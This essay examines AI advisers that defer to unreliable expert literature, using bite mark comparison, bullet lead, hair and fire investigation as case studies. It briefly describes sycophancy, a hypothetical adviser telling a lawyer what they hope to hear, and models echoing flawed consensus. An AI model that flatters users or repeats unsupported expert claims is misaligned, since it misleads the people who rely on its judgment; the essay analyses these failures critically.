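# AI advisers and unreliable expert literature: lessons from discredited forensic science

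## What does it mean for an AI adviser to defer to expert literature?

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a language model, that people consult for factual or professional judgment. Most of its knowledge of any specialised subject comes from expert literature: the papers, textbooks, standards, guidelines and court-accepted testimony in which experts state what they consider known. Relying on this literature is usually a strength, but it becomes a weakness when the field is wrong. Forensic science has unusually well-documented cases of this, because courts accepted several forensic methods for decades before anyone properly counted the errors.

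Suppose a dentist has testified that a defendant's teeth match a bite mark on a murder victim, and the defence lawyer asks an AI adviser whether that is strong evidence. The adviser draws on textbooks, journal articles and court rulings, all of which endorse bite mark comparison, and answers yes. It has misquoted nothing. The answer is still a bad one, because nobody has shown that examiners can do what the textbooks describe. (A current model would probably do better on this particular question, since the criticism of bite marks is by now in its training text too. The harder case is a field whose critics have written little so far.)

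The adviser in this example defers, which means it accepts a claim because of who endorses it, without weighing the evidence for it. People often do this and mostly should, since nobody can check all the science behind a medicine before taking it. But an adviser that defers can be no more reliable than the field it relies on. If it repeats all of a field's established claims, it will be right 95 percent of the time if 95 percent of them are true, and half the time if half are. Its answers will sound the same in both cases.

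Deference to expert literature is a different fault from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Suppose a defence lawyer asks about a bite-mark match, hoping to hear that it is weak evidence. A sycophantic adviser would say so and be right by luck, while a deferring adviser would wrongly say that the match is strong. If a prosecutor asked, both advisers would call the match strong, so an experimenter couldn't identify the fault from a single reply. The experimenter has to change one thing at a time, either what the user hopes to hear or who endorses the claim.

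### From the literature to the answer

Expert literature reaches the lawyer's answer by three routes, and they can pull in different directions.

The first influence is repetition in the training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word across a large body of writing, and training makes common continuations more probable. If a thousand documents present bite marks as a means of identification and twenty dispute it, the endorsing view starts out much more probable. (Developers remove duplicate pages and give some sources more weight, so the number of documents is not the only factor.) *Applications of contemporary artificial intelligence technology in forensic odontology*, a review from 2022, shows how endorsements accumulate. It gives the principle of bite mark analysis as "no two mouths are alike" and cites three earlier papers in support. The sentence appears just as often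 in the training text whether or not any of those papers tested the principle.

Developers then train the model further on ratings. People, or another model standing in for them, compare candidate answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A rater who knows no dentistry will probably check an answer against a textbook or a journal. Such a rater may well mark down the claim that a whole field lacks evidence, because cranks make such claims too.

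Many advisers also search for documents when a question arrives and add them to the model's input. For a question about bite marks, those documents could disagree. *Evaluation of Bitemark Analysis's Potential Application in Forensic Identification*, a systematic review from 2024, describes an analysis that relies on the uniqueness of human teeth. *Dental Radiographic/Digital Radiography Technology along with Biological Agents in Human Identification* (2022) asserts that bite marks are unique even between identical twins, and in the same sentence calls for validation before courts accept them. By contrast, *Forensic Odontology in the Digital Era* (2025) reports that the method's role as a primary identifier has shrunk considerably. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* quotes a US government finding that three premises lack support: that each person's teeth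 are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can capture and interpret it.

An adviser that retrieved only the first two of these papers would have little reason to give the lawyer the information in the last two. It could not resolve this by comparing publication dates, because the 2024 review was published after the period that Interpol's review covers.

### What a match claims, and how to test it

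In forensic pattern comparison, an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, a fired cartridge, or a mark on skin, with a known sample from a suspect. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), divides this work into steps. The examiner identifies features in both samples, compares them, and applies a rule to decide whether they are similar enough to declare a match. When the sample is DNA from one person, each step follows a precise protocol that leaves little to human judgment. Bite mark examiners rely almost entirely on judgment, starting with whether the injury is a bite at all.

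A match means little unless one knows how many other people would also match. PCAST gives the example of an expert who testifies that a stretch of a particular gene is exactly 174 units long in both of two DNA samples. Most jurors could not tell whether this was strong evidence. It is weak, because more than 99.9 percent of people have a stretch of that length. Jurors could use their own experience to judge how unlikely a fit between two torn halves of a ransom note was, but with the gene they depend wholly on the expert, roughly as someone who asks an AI adviser a technical question depends on the adviser.

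Statisticians distinguish reliability, which is whether examiners agree, from validity, which is whether they are right. *NIST Scientific Foundation Reviews* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2018), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides variation between results into two kinds. Repeatability concerns the variation that remains when the same person repeats the same procedure in the same laboratory, and reproducibility concerns the variation between different people, laboratories and equipment. A method can do well on both and still be wrong, since examiners who learned from the same textbook can share the same mistake. Lawyers and PCAST use "reliability" in a wider sense that includes accuracy. The term field-level reliability, meaning how often the claims that a field treats as established turn out to be true, follows this wider usage.

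A method has foundational validity when suitable tests show that it can, in principle, give correct answers at a known error rate. PCAST asks for several independent studies under conditions like those of real casework. It uses the term "validity as applied" for the separate question of whether an examiner applied the method properly in a particular case.

For methods that depend on judgment, the suitable test is a black-box study. Nobody can inspect the reasoning in an examiner's head, so researchers treat it as a sealed box: they hand many examiners many pairs of samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the mistakes. The mistake that convicts innocent people is the false positive, and its rate is

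false positive rate = (different-source pairs that examiners call a match) ÷ (all different-source pairs they judge)

If examiners judge 1,000 pairs from different sources and call 20 of them a match, the false positive rate is 2 percent. That rate is different from the chance that a given match is wrong. At that rate, comparing one mark with 500 innocent people would produce about ten false matches, and each would look as good as the real one. Calculating the probability of guilt from the error rate takes a further step using the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false).

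A study's design strongly affects the error rate it reports. Several bite mark studies used what PCAST calls a closed-set design, in which the true source is always among the candidates, so an examiner can get the right answer by picking the least bad fit. In real casework, the true source may not be among the suspects. PCAST also found signs within the older firearms studies that many of them had understated the false positive rate at least a hundredfold. Even a sound average may not apply to a particular case. Butler and colleagues point out that a rate across all laboratories and all samples can be irrelevant to one smudged print.

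An adviser needs to be calibrated, meaning that claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true 80 percent of the time. Forensic experts and their audiences have been badly miscalibrated. PCAST cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified to one error in every 11 million cases, while the FBI's own black-box study is consistent with a false positive rate as high as 1 in 306. In an online experiment that PCAST also cites, mock jurors guessed that a qualified examiner would wrongly match a bite mark about once in a million times. The available studies typically found rates above one in ten, roughly 100,000 times the jurors' guess. An adviser that adopted the field's own estimate of its accuracy would inherit an error of that size even if it read every source correctly.

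### The reviews of 2009 and 2016

Most of what outsiders know about these error rates goes back to two American reviews. Congress ordered the first in 2005, and the National Research Council published it in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It is often called the National Academy of Sciences report, because the council carried out the academy's studies. Harry T. Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a statistician, chaired the council's 17-member committee, which included crime laboratory directors and medical examiners as well as academic scientists and lawyers.

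Congress had asked mainly about resources, staffing and best practice, and the National Research Council committee decided early that it could not evaluate each discipline in detail. It still concluded that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

The second review covered what the first had left undone. President Obama asked PCAST, a group of leading scientists and engineers who advised the White House, what further scientific steps could help ensure the validity of forensic evidence. A working group under the geneticist Eric Lander went through more than 2,000 papers and judged the methods one at a time.

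| Method | PCAST's finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple two-person mixture | Foundationally valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when it depends on an examiner's judgment; some software valid in limited conditions |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 (FBI study) or 1 in 18 (another laboratory's study) |
| Firearms | Short of the standard: only one suitable study, with a false positive rate of about 1 in 66 |
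| Shoeprints, when tied to one particular shoe | No suitable studies |
| Bite marks | Far from the standard, with little prospect of reaching it |
| Hair under the microscope | No full evaluation, but the studies that the Justice Department cited do not establish validity |

These verdicts differ in kind, and an adviser that described them all as "discredited" would be making a new mistake. Firearms analysis lacked a second good study in 2016, which leaves open whether it works, whereas bite mark comparison had done badly in the existing studies.

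The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 district attorneys, immediately wrote to the president that it had substantial concern about the PCAST report's logic. Butler and colleagues relay a legal scholar's list of the main criticisms, including that PCAST was biased against forensic science, used a narrow and idiosyncratic definition of validity, and ignored strong evidence, and that practitioners' experience deserves weight. PCAST (2017) responded in an addendum and maintained its central point that empirical claims must be tested empirically.

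The complaint about the definition has some force, since the definition requires several independent studies and reasonable people could accept fewer. The appeal to experience is much weaker. Examiners seldom learn for certain whether a match in casework was correct, so they can practice for thirty years with almost no feedback.

The two reviews are also less independent of each other than they look. Judge Edwards co-chaired both the first review and the panel of senior advisers to the second, and the statistician Karen Kafadar sat on both bodies. The senior advisers gave guidance but did not have to endorse the findings. An AI adviser that repeats PCAST instead of the textbooks is still deferring. This is an improvement because PCAST's conclusions, unlike an appeal to professional consensus, rest on error counts that an outsider can look up and recompute.

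### Two ways for a court to decide

American courts have their own rules for when to trust a field. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court in Washington considered whether to admit the results of a blood-pressure lie detector, a forerunner of the polygraph. In the passage that the LSU Law Center's *The Frye Rule* reproduces, the judges acknowledged that the line between an experimental method and a proven one is hard to draw. They instead required a method to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The lie detector had not, so they excluded its results.

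Frye is itself a rule of deference. The judge asks only whether the relevant experts accept the method, not whether it works, so the result depends on who counts as the field. The judges in 1923 looked to physiologists and psychologists, not to lie detector operators. PCAST reads this as a reason to include statisticians and measurement scientists in the field for any comparison method.

Courts have often defined the relevant experts more narrowly. According to *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* (Morgan, 2024), appeals courts have treated the American Board of Forensic Odontology as an authority on whether bite mark comparison is generally accepted. Forensic dentists run that board, and many of them perform the comparisons. Acceptance by a method's own practitioners is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

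In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced Frye in the federal courts. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* made the trial judge a gatekeeper who must determine whether the reasoning behind expert testimony is scientifically valid. The Court listed things for the judge to consider:

- whether anyone can test the technique, and has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
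- whether standards control its operation
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it

By 2016 more than half the states had rules along these lines, and the rest kept Frye or a variant of it.

Although Daubert formally ends the deference, it has changed less in criminal cases than one might expect. Its peer review and acceptance criteria still rely on the field's own judgment. The Court also called the inquiry flexible, and appeals courts overturn a trial judge's ruling only for an abuse of discretion. The National Research Council found that in published opinions, trial judges rarely excluded or restricted the prosecution's experts, though many rulings never produce a published opinion.

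In a 2003 fingerprint case that the National Research Council cites, a federal appeals court reasoned that waiting for more research would "make the best the enemy of the good". The court had a point, because courts have to decide on the evidence they have now, and so does an adviser with a user waiting. But the court assumed that the method was good, which would need the missing research to establish.

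A court ruling that admits a method may reflect little more than the field's own acceptance of it, yet later textbooks and rulings can cite that ruling as further support. According to an Australian and New Zealand guideline quoted by Butler and colleagues, acceptance in court does not confirm a method's scientific validity. The defence lawyer's adviser found that textbooks, journals and judges agreed and counted them as three independent sources, when they may have been closer to one.

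## How did bite mark comparison become accepted expert knowledge?

American courts began admitting bite mark comparison before anyone had shown that it worked. One court admitted it without having to decide whether it was reliable, and later courts relied on earlier rulings. Meanwhile, the dentists who made the comparisons built a profession whose publications gave courts more to cite. None of this required bad faith. In *The Bite Mark Dentists and the Counterattack on Forensic Science Reform*, Zalman and Windell harshly criticize the method's defenders, but even they attribute most wrongful convictions involving bite marks to ordinary human error.

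### From a piece of cheese to a line of precedent

Accounts of bite mark evidence usually start with *Doyle v. State*, a Texas burglary case from 1954. The burglar had left behind a piece of cheese with tooth marks in it. The sheriff had the suspect bite another piece, and a firearms examiner and a dentist both testified that the same teeth had marked both pieces. On appeal, the defence argued that biting the cheese amounted to a confession without the required warning. It did not challenge the comparison, so the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals never had to decide whether such comparisons were reliable. But later readers of the law reports would have seen that the state's highest criminal court had upheld a conviction that relied on tooth marks.

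Six years later, Ron Fearnhead, a British dentist, tested the idea. *Bitemark Analysis*, a draft NIST review (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), describes how he correctly matched bites in cheese, apples and chocolate to models of the biters' teeth. But he also found a model from outside the experiment that fitted the marks "just as perfectly". If he had counted only his correct matches, the method would have seemed to work well. He concluded that courts should never admit an identification from tooth marks bruised into flesh.

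American courts, by contrast, admitted bite mark comparison. In *People v. Marx* (1975), three dentists testified that the defendant had bitten a homicide victim on the nose. The California Court of Appeal acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. It still accepted the testimony, partly because the dentists had used familiar tools such as casts, X-rays and photographs, and the trial court could judge the fit for itself from the exhibits. This reasoning treats a bite like the torn ransom note, but nobody can tell by looking how many other people's teeth would fit as well.

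The wound in *Marx* was unusually deep and clear. A year later, in *People v. Milone*, an Illinois appeals court accepted bite mark evidence even though dentists for the two sides disagreed about it. The court described the method as a logical extension of the accepted principle that everyone's teeth are unique. That principle was accepted in large part because forensic dentists routinely identify human remains from dental records. Those records cover the whole mouth, whereas a bite usually marks only the front teeth, and the skin it marks can stretch.

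Famous cases also helped bite mark comparison gain acceptance. In a statement in *McCrory v. Alabama*, Supreme Court Justice Sotomayor (2024) recalls that the dentist Richard Souviron gained notoriety when his testimony helped to convict the serial killer Ted Bundy in 1979. A correct verdict is a weak test of the method, though it feels like a successful one, because it doesn't show how often the same dentist would have matched an innocent man.

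From then on, courts had plenty of rulings to cite. In 2009 the National Research Council complained, in a passage that Sotomayor quotes, that courts routinely admitted even the weakest forensic methods based on "earlier decisions rather than facts established at a hearing". *Marx* was one court's view of one wound, and thirty rulings that cite it contain about as much evidence of accuracy as *Marx* alone.

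### How the literature filled up

In 1976, forensic dentists founded the American Board of Forensic Odontology to certify practitioners. Certification gave courts an easy way to tell qualified experts from unqualified ones. It showed that a dentist had training and experience, but it included no error rate, so courts could not use it to judge whether certified experts were right.

The board published its first guidelines for bite mark analysis in 1986. They standardised how dentists photographed injuries, took impressions and described what they saw. This was useful, but a dentist can follow a procedure perfectly and still reach a wrong answer. The guidelines were also voluntary. Sauerwein and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which practitioners mostly followed the guidelines on collecting evidence, but followed personal preference on photography and bite impressions.

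NIST writes "bitemark" as one word, following a 2011 textbook in which the forensic dentist Mark Bernstein called this the more progressive form. He thought the one-word spelling showed that dentists had "accumulated a sufficient body of knowledge to dignify the form".

Some of that knowledge came from experiments, two of which were important to the case that teeth are unique. In 1982, Reidar Sognnaes and colleagues used a computer to compare the bite patterns of five pairs of identical twins and reported that the twins' patterns differed. They gave no measure of how similar the patterns were or how large the measurement error was. The 2022 radiography paper's claim about identical twins may well go back to those five pairs.

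In the other study, from 1984, Raymond Rawson and colleagues examined X-ray images of 397 wax bites and estimated that the teeth of the lower jaw alone could be arranged in about 6 trillion ways. They inferred that a match on five teeth would be enough to be confident that no one else could have made the mark.

Numbers like this are easy to reach by multiplication. If each of six front teeth could sit in 135 distinguishable positions, there would be 135⁶, or about 6 trillion, possible arrangements. Using that number to calculate the chance that two people share an arrangement requires assuming that every position is equally common and that each tooth's position is independent of its neighbours', but teeth crowd each other in familiar ways. Rawson's team could have checked more directly by counting how many of the 78,606 pairs among their 397 bites looked alike but, as Sauerwein and colleagues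 point out, they did not compare the bites with each other. When Mary Bush and colleagues reran the analysis in 2011 with 344 dental casts, they found that tooth positions cluster and that similar mouths turned up more often than Rawson's team had found.

Someone who looked into the method in 1990 would therefore have found appellate rulings from several states, a certifying board, official guidelines, and a probability with twelve zeros. They could also have found Fearnhead's experiment, by then thirty years old, but far more sources supported the method.

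### Three premises, and what NIST found on each

For a bite mark to point to a suspect, three things have to hold:

1. People's front teeth differ enough to tell them apart.
2. Skin records those differences accurately.
3. Examiners can read the record and compare it correctly with a suspect's teeth.

An identification fails if any one of them fails. NIST's review examined each in turn. Its four authors, none of them a dentist or a lawyer, drew on about 400 publications and gave experimental data priority over case reports and commentary. They also drew on a two-day workshop in 2019, where almost 50 practitioners, researchers, statisticians and others discussed the method. NIST published the draft in October 2022 and the final version in March 2023. It describes the changes as minor, and the conclusions stayed the same.

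The authors found that nobody had established how common particular features of the front teeth are in any population. They cite a 2015 review that started from more than 1,200 articles. It found only four studies whose authors claimed to have shown that each person's teeth are unique, and nine in which researchers had found matches between different people's teeth. Participants at the 2019 workshop thought it "highly unlikely" that any features could define a person's teeth as individual.

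The evidence on skin is worse for the method. In one experiment, researchers pressed dental stamps into the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in one of four positions. The marks changed with the position. Tooth width was off by as much as 53.8 percent and arch width by as much as 41.9 percent. The distortion also varied within a single mark, so an examiner could not correct for it by rescaling the photograph. Bush and colleagues made repeated bites with a single set of teeth and found that no two marks looked the same.

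Other researchers tested whether bite marks on cadavers could at least be used to rule out people who had not made them. In one study, examiners could not exclude up to 16 percent of the sets of teeth that had not made the bite. If that rate held in real cases, examiners would be unable to rule out as many as 1,600 people in a town of 10,000 adults. Sauerwein and colleagues expect exclusion to be less reliable in real cases, because living victims struggle, their skin swells and heals, and the conditions are not controlled as they were in the experiments.

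The review concluded that examiners may disagree about which features a mark shows, who could have made it, and whether it is a bite at all.

### Can dentists recognise a bite?

The best-known evidence on that last point comes from inside the profession. In 2015, the forensic dentists Adam Freeman and Iain Pretty presented a study of a decision tree, a flowchart meant to guide the board's members through an examination. They sent photographs of 100 patterned injuries to dentists whom the board had certified. Thirty-nine of them, with about 20 years of experience on average, completed the whole set. They answered up to three questions about each photograph:

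- Is there enough evidence to give an opinion on whether this is a human bite?
- Is it a human bite, suggestive of one, or not one?
- Does it show distinct arches and individual tooth marks?

All 39 dentists gave the same answer to the first question for only 4 of the 100 injuries. This often-quoted figure is a bit unfair, because unanimity among 39 people is a demanding standard. If each dentist independently gave the most common answer 97 percent of the time, they would be unanimous on only about 30 injuries. Agreement among at least 90 percent of the dentists is a more informative measure, and they reached it on the first question for 20 injuries, on the first two questions for 16, and on all three for 8.

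The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it was not a black-box study. The question of whether there is enough evidence may not have a correct answer. But an injury either is a human bite or isn't, so when certified examiners disagree about that, some of them are wrong. Examiners also make this judgment before comparing the injury with a suspect's teeth, so a dentist who mistakes a bruise from some other cause for a bite will go on to look for the person whose teeth fit it.

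NIST's review had some practical effect. According to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), the NIST-supported organisation that develops forensic standards soon revised its dental subcommittee's remit to exclude standards for recognising bite marks, comparing them or identifying people from them.

### The dentists' reply

Forensic dentists had already defended the method in 2018, in a journal editorial with eleven authors. Zalman and Windell object that the editorial described improved standards and training without answering the evidence that the method is unreliable. The certifying board, a society of forensic dentists, and the dental section of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) jointly wrote the reply to NIST. *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video* addresses the criticism more directly than the editorial did, going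 through the review's findings one by one. The dentists agree that it remains uncertain how accurately the pattern of teeth transfers to skin, that the field needs better data on how common dental features are, and that disagreement among examiners is a major issue.

The dentists' main objection is that NIST criticised a practice they had given up. They no longer attribute a bite mark to one person, so they regard uniqueness as irrelevant. The practice had indeed changed. The board's 2018 guidelines do not approve the word "match" and let an examiner conclude only that a suspect is excluded, that the suspect is not excluded, or that the result is inconclusive. The strongest statement against a suspect is now that the suspect's teeth could have made the mark. Without the missing population data, a jury cannot tell how much weight to give that statement. The dentists compare teeth to height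 and eye colour, which help to identify people without being unique. The comparison would work if dentists could measure the features of teeth from a bruise as accurately as height can be measured with a tape, and knew how common each feature was.

They also argue that exclusion protects innocent suspects, and that NIST should have asked whether questioning exclusion was right. I think this is the most sympathetic part of the reply, since forensic dentists have helped free wrongly convicted people.

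Bite mark comparison depends on skin recording teeth accurately. If the same teeth can leave marks that look different, an examiner can wrongly exclude the real biter, and investigators then turn to someone else.

Several of the dentists' other points are valid. A partial pattern can still have value, as partial fingerprints show. NIST did not examine whether firmer parts of the body might record a bite well enough for some purposes, or whether examiners can at least tell a child's bite from an adult's, which could matter a great deal in an abuse case. The dentists are also right that nobody knows how many bite mark opinions DNA has confirmed. Exonerations reveal only some of the method's failures, so they cannot supply an error rate. However, this leaves the method untested, and people who want a court to rely on it need an error rate to support their case.

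The complaint about expertise is only partly fair. No dentist co-wrote the review, but two sat on the committee that planned the workshop. One of them, Robert Barsley, was the lead author of the 2018 editorial. Anyone could comment on the draft for two months, and NIST (2022) lists nine comments.

The dentists also object that NIST relied on an unpublished 2016 study that had not gone through peer review, probably a later presentation of Freeman and Pretty's work. That is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Their suggestion that such studies may reveal poor training rather than a flaw in the method is a weaker objection, because courts had been hearing from dentists with that training for decades.

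### Two convictions

Charles McCrory's case shows that a claim can remain accepted after the expert who made it withdraws it. An Alabama jury convicted McCrory in 1985 of killing his wife, Julie, after Souviron testified that McCrory's teeth had made marks on her body. In 2001, Souviron told *Newsweek* that a positive identification from a bite mark was impossible. McCrory cited this the next year in a petition, which a state court dismissed. He tried again in 2020, this time with a sworn statement in which Souviron fully recanted. Two other forensic dentists testified without pay that the injury was not a human bite mark. As Sotomayor recounts, the state responded by introducing the transcript of the original trial.

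The state court refused a new trial in part because Souviron had complied with the standards of 1985. By that reasoning, later findings cannot undermine a claim that the field once accepted. The court added that jurors could have compared the mould of McCrory's teeth with the mark themselves, much as the California court had reasoned in *Marx* 46 years earlier. The Intercept (2024) reports that prosecutors had made the same argument and had begun calling the injury "teeth marks" instead of a bite mark.

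The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024. Sotomayor agreed with that decision because lower federal courts had not yet worked through such claims, but she also explained why the law handles discredited science so badly. Rules on new evidence suit discoveries made on a particular date, such as finding a hidden murder weapon, but scientific opinion shifts gradually. A prisoner who files early can offer only doubts, and one who waits may hear that the claim is too late or that a court has already rejected it.

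Federal judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. vacated McCrory's conviction on September 21, 2026, and called bite mark analysis "grossly unreliable". His order gave Alabama six months to move to retry McCrory or release him. *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026) reports that the state attorney general's office asked Huffaker to reconsider and that McCrory was still in prison in late October.

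Legislation can speed this up. In 2012, the California Supreme Court refused to free William Richards even though the dentist in his case had recanted. The legislature then widened the definition of false evidence to include expert opinions that the expert has repudiated or that later science has undermined, and in 2016 the same court granted Richards relief. Texas had passed the first law of this kind in 2013. Louisiana passed a factual innocence statute in 2021. Reutter (2026) reports in *Louisiana Supreme Court Announces Framework Governing Factual Innocence Claims* that the state's supreme court first applied it in the case of Jimmie Duncan.

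A jury convicted Duncan in 1998 of murdering Haley Oliveaux, his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, and he spent 27 years under a death sentence. Duncan has always maintained that he left her in the bath while he washed dishes and came back to find her face down in the water. The jury heard an analysis by the dentist Michael West that linked marks on her body to Duncan's teeth. *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025) reports that West himself did not testify because the certifying board had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks.

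Duncan's lawyers later obtained a 1993 video that shows a dentist repeatedly grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's face and arm during the post-mortem examination. They argue that the marks were fraudulent. If so, the case is weak evidence about the accuracy of bite mark comparison, because even a perfect method would match a mark to the mould that made it. It is better evidence of how long a correction can take. West has since said that he no longer considers the method reliable enough for court, yet prosecutors continued to defend the conviction, partly by arguing that the method was accepted at the time of the trial.

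Judge Alvin Sharp threw out Duncan's conviction in April 2025, after experts testified that the bite mark analysis was not scientifically defensible and that the child may have drowned by accident. Duncan has been out on bail since late 2025. The Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Sharp's decision on June 29, 2026. Death Penalty Information Center's *Louisiana Supreme Court Affirms Lower Court's Vacatur and Factual Innocence Finding* quotes the district attorney, Steve Tew, as saying that the state did not need the bite marks to place Duncan alone with the child. Tew had said before the Supreme Court ruled that he would retry Duncan if he lost. *He Spent 27 Years on Death Row as a Wrongfully Convicted Man* (Webster and Flynn, 2026) reports that Tew has until June 2027 to decide whether to retry him.

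## Did other discredited forensic methods fail in the same way?

Most did not. Bite mark comparison lacks support at every step, but most of the other methods that courts came to doubt had some sound steps and one bad one, and the bad step differed between methods. A check that catches one kind of failure can therefore miss another. For example, an AI adviser that verified every chemical measurement in the literature on bullet lead would have found very little wrong.

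### Bullet lead: a good measurement and an unsupported inference

Examiners usually link a bullet to a gun by the scratches that the barrel leaves on it. They cannot do this when police have no gun or the bullet is too mangled. From the 1960s, FBI examiners in such cases measured the trace elements in the bullet's lead and compared them with those in the suspect's unused cartridges. If the amounts agreed, they testified that the bullets probably came from the same "source".

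In 2002 the FBI asked the National Research Council to check the method. The council's report, *Forensic Analysis* (2004), assessed the chemistry, the statistics and the interpretation separately. It found the chemistry acceptable because no available technique measured the seven chosen elements better.

The FBI's statistical methods needed correction. Under its written procedure, called chaining, the FBI compared bullets one after another and grouped those it could not tell apart. These groups could grow too large, because bullet A can resemble B and B can resemble C even when A and C differ. FBI staff gave the council the impression that they had already switched to an unwritten procedure, for which the bureau claimed a false match probability of 1 in 2,500.

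Even if that figure was right, it only measures how often bullets of different composition will look the same. A juror needs to know how many other people own bullets of the same composition. American manufacturers make bullets mostly from lead recycled from car batteries, which is melted in batches of very different sizes. The council estimated that one uniform batch could yield as few as 12,000 small-calibre bullets or as many as 35 million. At 50 to a box, that is between 240 and 700,000 boxes.

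Bullets in a single box also vary in composition, because manufacturers mix bullets in bins before packing them. The FBI's own research had found as many as 14 compositions in one box. So two bullets from the same box might differ, and bullets that belonged to strangers might match.

To give a likelihood ratio, an examiner would have to know how often a bullet from an unrelated person would match, which depends on local sales. If the only shop in a small town had stocked a single batch, half the gun owners there might have matching bullets. The council looked for data on where ammunition goes, but manufacturers either had none or would not release it.

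The council didn't recommend abandoning the method. It thought a match made it more likely that the samples came from the same batch and could have some value in court. The FBI suspended testing, studied the report for 14 months, and stopped for good in September 2005, mainly because neither scientists nor manufacturers could say what a match meant. This is about as good a response as a field can make, since the bureau had requested the review itself and then went further than the reviewers asked.

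Old conclusions still proved hard to withdraw. The FBI (2007) counted about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s in which it had examined bullet lead, and it had written to about 300 laboratories and agencies about them. Two years after those letters, reporting by *The Washington Post* and CBS News persuaded the bureau that its message had been unclear and had not reached the right people. An AI adviser faces a similar problem when its training documents include the old conclusions but not the notice withdrawing them.

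### Hair: a cautious literature and overconfident witnesses

In microscopic hair comparison, an examiner compares a hair from a crime scene with a sample of perhaps 50 hairs from a suspect, looking at more than 20 features. Because hairs from one head differ, examiners may accept the crime scene hair if it falls within the range of the sample, even if it doesn't match any single hair in every feature. This makes matches easier to find. The larger problem was that nobody knew how many other people's hair would fit just as well (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023, *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*).

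Specialists had recognised this early. By 1976, the prominent hair researcher Barry Gaudette held that an examiner should never name one person as the source of a hair. The FBI's more senior representatives accepted this too at a symposium the bureau hosted in 1985.

FBI witnesses went on doing it anyway. In 2015 the bureau announced the results of a review of 268 trials in which its examiners' hair testimony had counted against the defendant. In 257 of them, or 96 percent, the examiner had made statements that went beyond the science. The reviewers looked for three kinds:

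- The examiner implied that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else.
- The examiner gave a probability, or called such a match rare, without data on how common the features were.
- The examiner cited years of casework in which hairs from different people had hardly ever looked alike.

The last of these is weak evidence, because an examiner who works one case at a time seldom compares a new hair with all the earlier ones and so has little chance of noticing a coincidental match. Rawson's team had also failed to compare its wax bites with one another.

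*FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' version of the announcement, adds that 26 of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or reports. Defendants were sentenced to death in at least 35 of the trials, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those. By 2018, errors had been found in 450 of 484 transcripts, or 93 percent.

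The 96 percent is the share of trials with an exaggerated statement. An examiner can exaggerate the meaning of a correct match, so some news reports were wrong to treat the figure as proof that the whole field was fake. Cole and colleagues point out that it is compatible with any false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. Outsiders cannot check the 96 percent figure because the FBI has not released the transcripts, the names of the cases or a full account of how it coded them.

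A 2002 FBI study provides better evidence about accuracy. In it, DNA testing showed that 11 percent of the hairs examiners had matched came from different people, according to PCAST. That figure is a share of declared matches, whereas a false positive rate is a share of all different-source pairs. Suppose 11 of 100 declared matches were wrong. The false positive rate would be 37 percent if examiners had judged 30 different-source pairs in total, but 1 percent if they had judged 1,100.

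The claims grew stronger between the laboratory report and the closing argument. The FBI found overstatements in half of the 1,729 written laboratory reports it reviewed, compared with 93 percent of the transcripts. Cole and colleagues think the wish to win at trial is the most plausible reason, though they note that testimony is also longer and leaves more room for mistakes. Lawyers could then strengthen the claims further. In the Central Park jogger case, the hair examiner testified only that hairs on one of the accused teenagers, Kevin Richardson, could have come from the victim. In her closing argument, the prosecutor described hairs that "matched". An FBI unit chief later concluded that the hairs had not been suitable for comparison.

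Here an adviser that deferred to the research literature would have done better than one that deferred to testimony, as long as it preserved the researchers' caution. But cautious wording only partly solves the problem. Cole and colleagues examined cases in which courts had later cleared the defendant, and found that state and local examiners had overstated their evidence in 39 percent of them. In the other 61 percent, examiners had used language that the FBI considers appropriate, such as "consistent with", and juries had still convicted. "Consistent with" is true whether one person in ten would fit or one in ten million. An adviser that repeats the phrase without giving the frequency, or saying that nobody knows it, has not told the user how strong the evidence is.

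### Fire: rules of thumb that pointed to the wrong place

Fire investigators traditionally used rules of thumb to interpret a burnt room. They took the lowest burning and the deepest charring to mark where the fire began, and certain floor patterns to mean that someone had poured petrol or another fuel. The charring rule is reasonable for a fire that goes out early, because the place that has burned longest is usually the most damaged.

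Locating a fire's origin by the heaviest burn damage stops working after flashover, when the hot gas under the ceiling reaches roughly 600°C and the fire spreads to the whole room. Oxygen then runs short, and the fire burns hardest wherever fresh air gets in, which may be far from where it started. Heat radiating down from the gas layer can also scorch the floor in patterns that investigators used to attribute to poured fuel.

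In 2005, instructors from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives tested whether fire investigators could tell where a fire had started. They built and furnished two nearly identical rooms, started a fire in a different place in each, and let the fires burn for about two minutes after flashover. Some hours later, 53 investigators walked through both rooms and wrote down which quarter of each room they thought the fire had started in. *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* (Carman, 2013) reports that three of the 53 were right about the first room, and a different three were right about the second.

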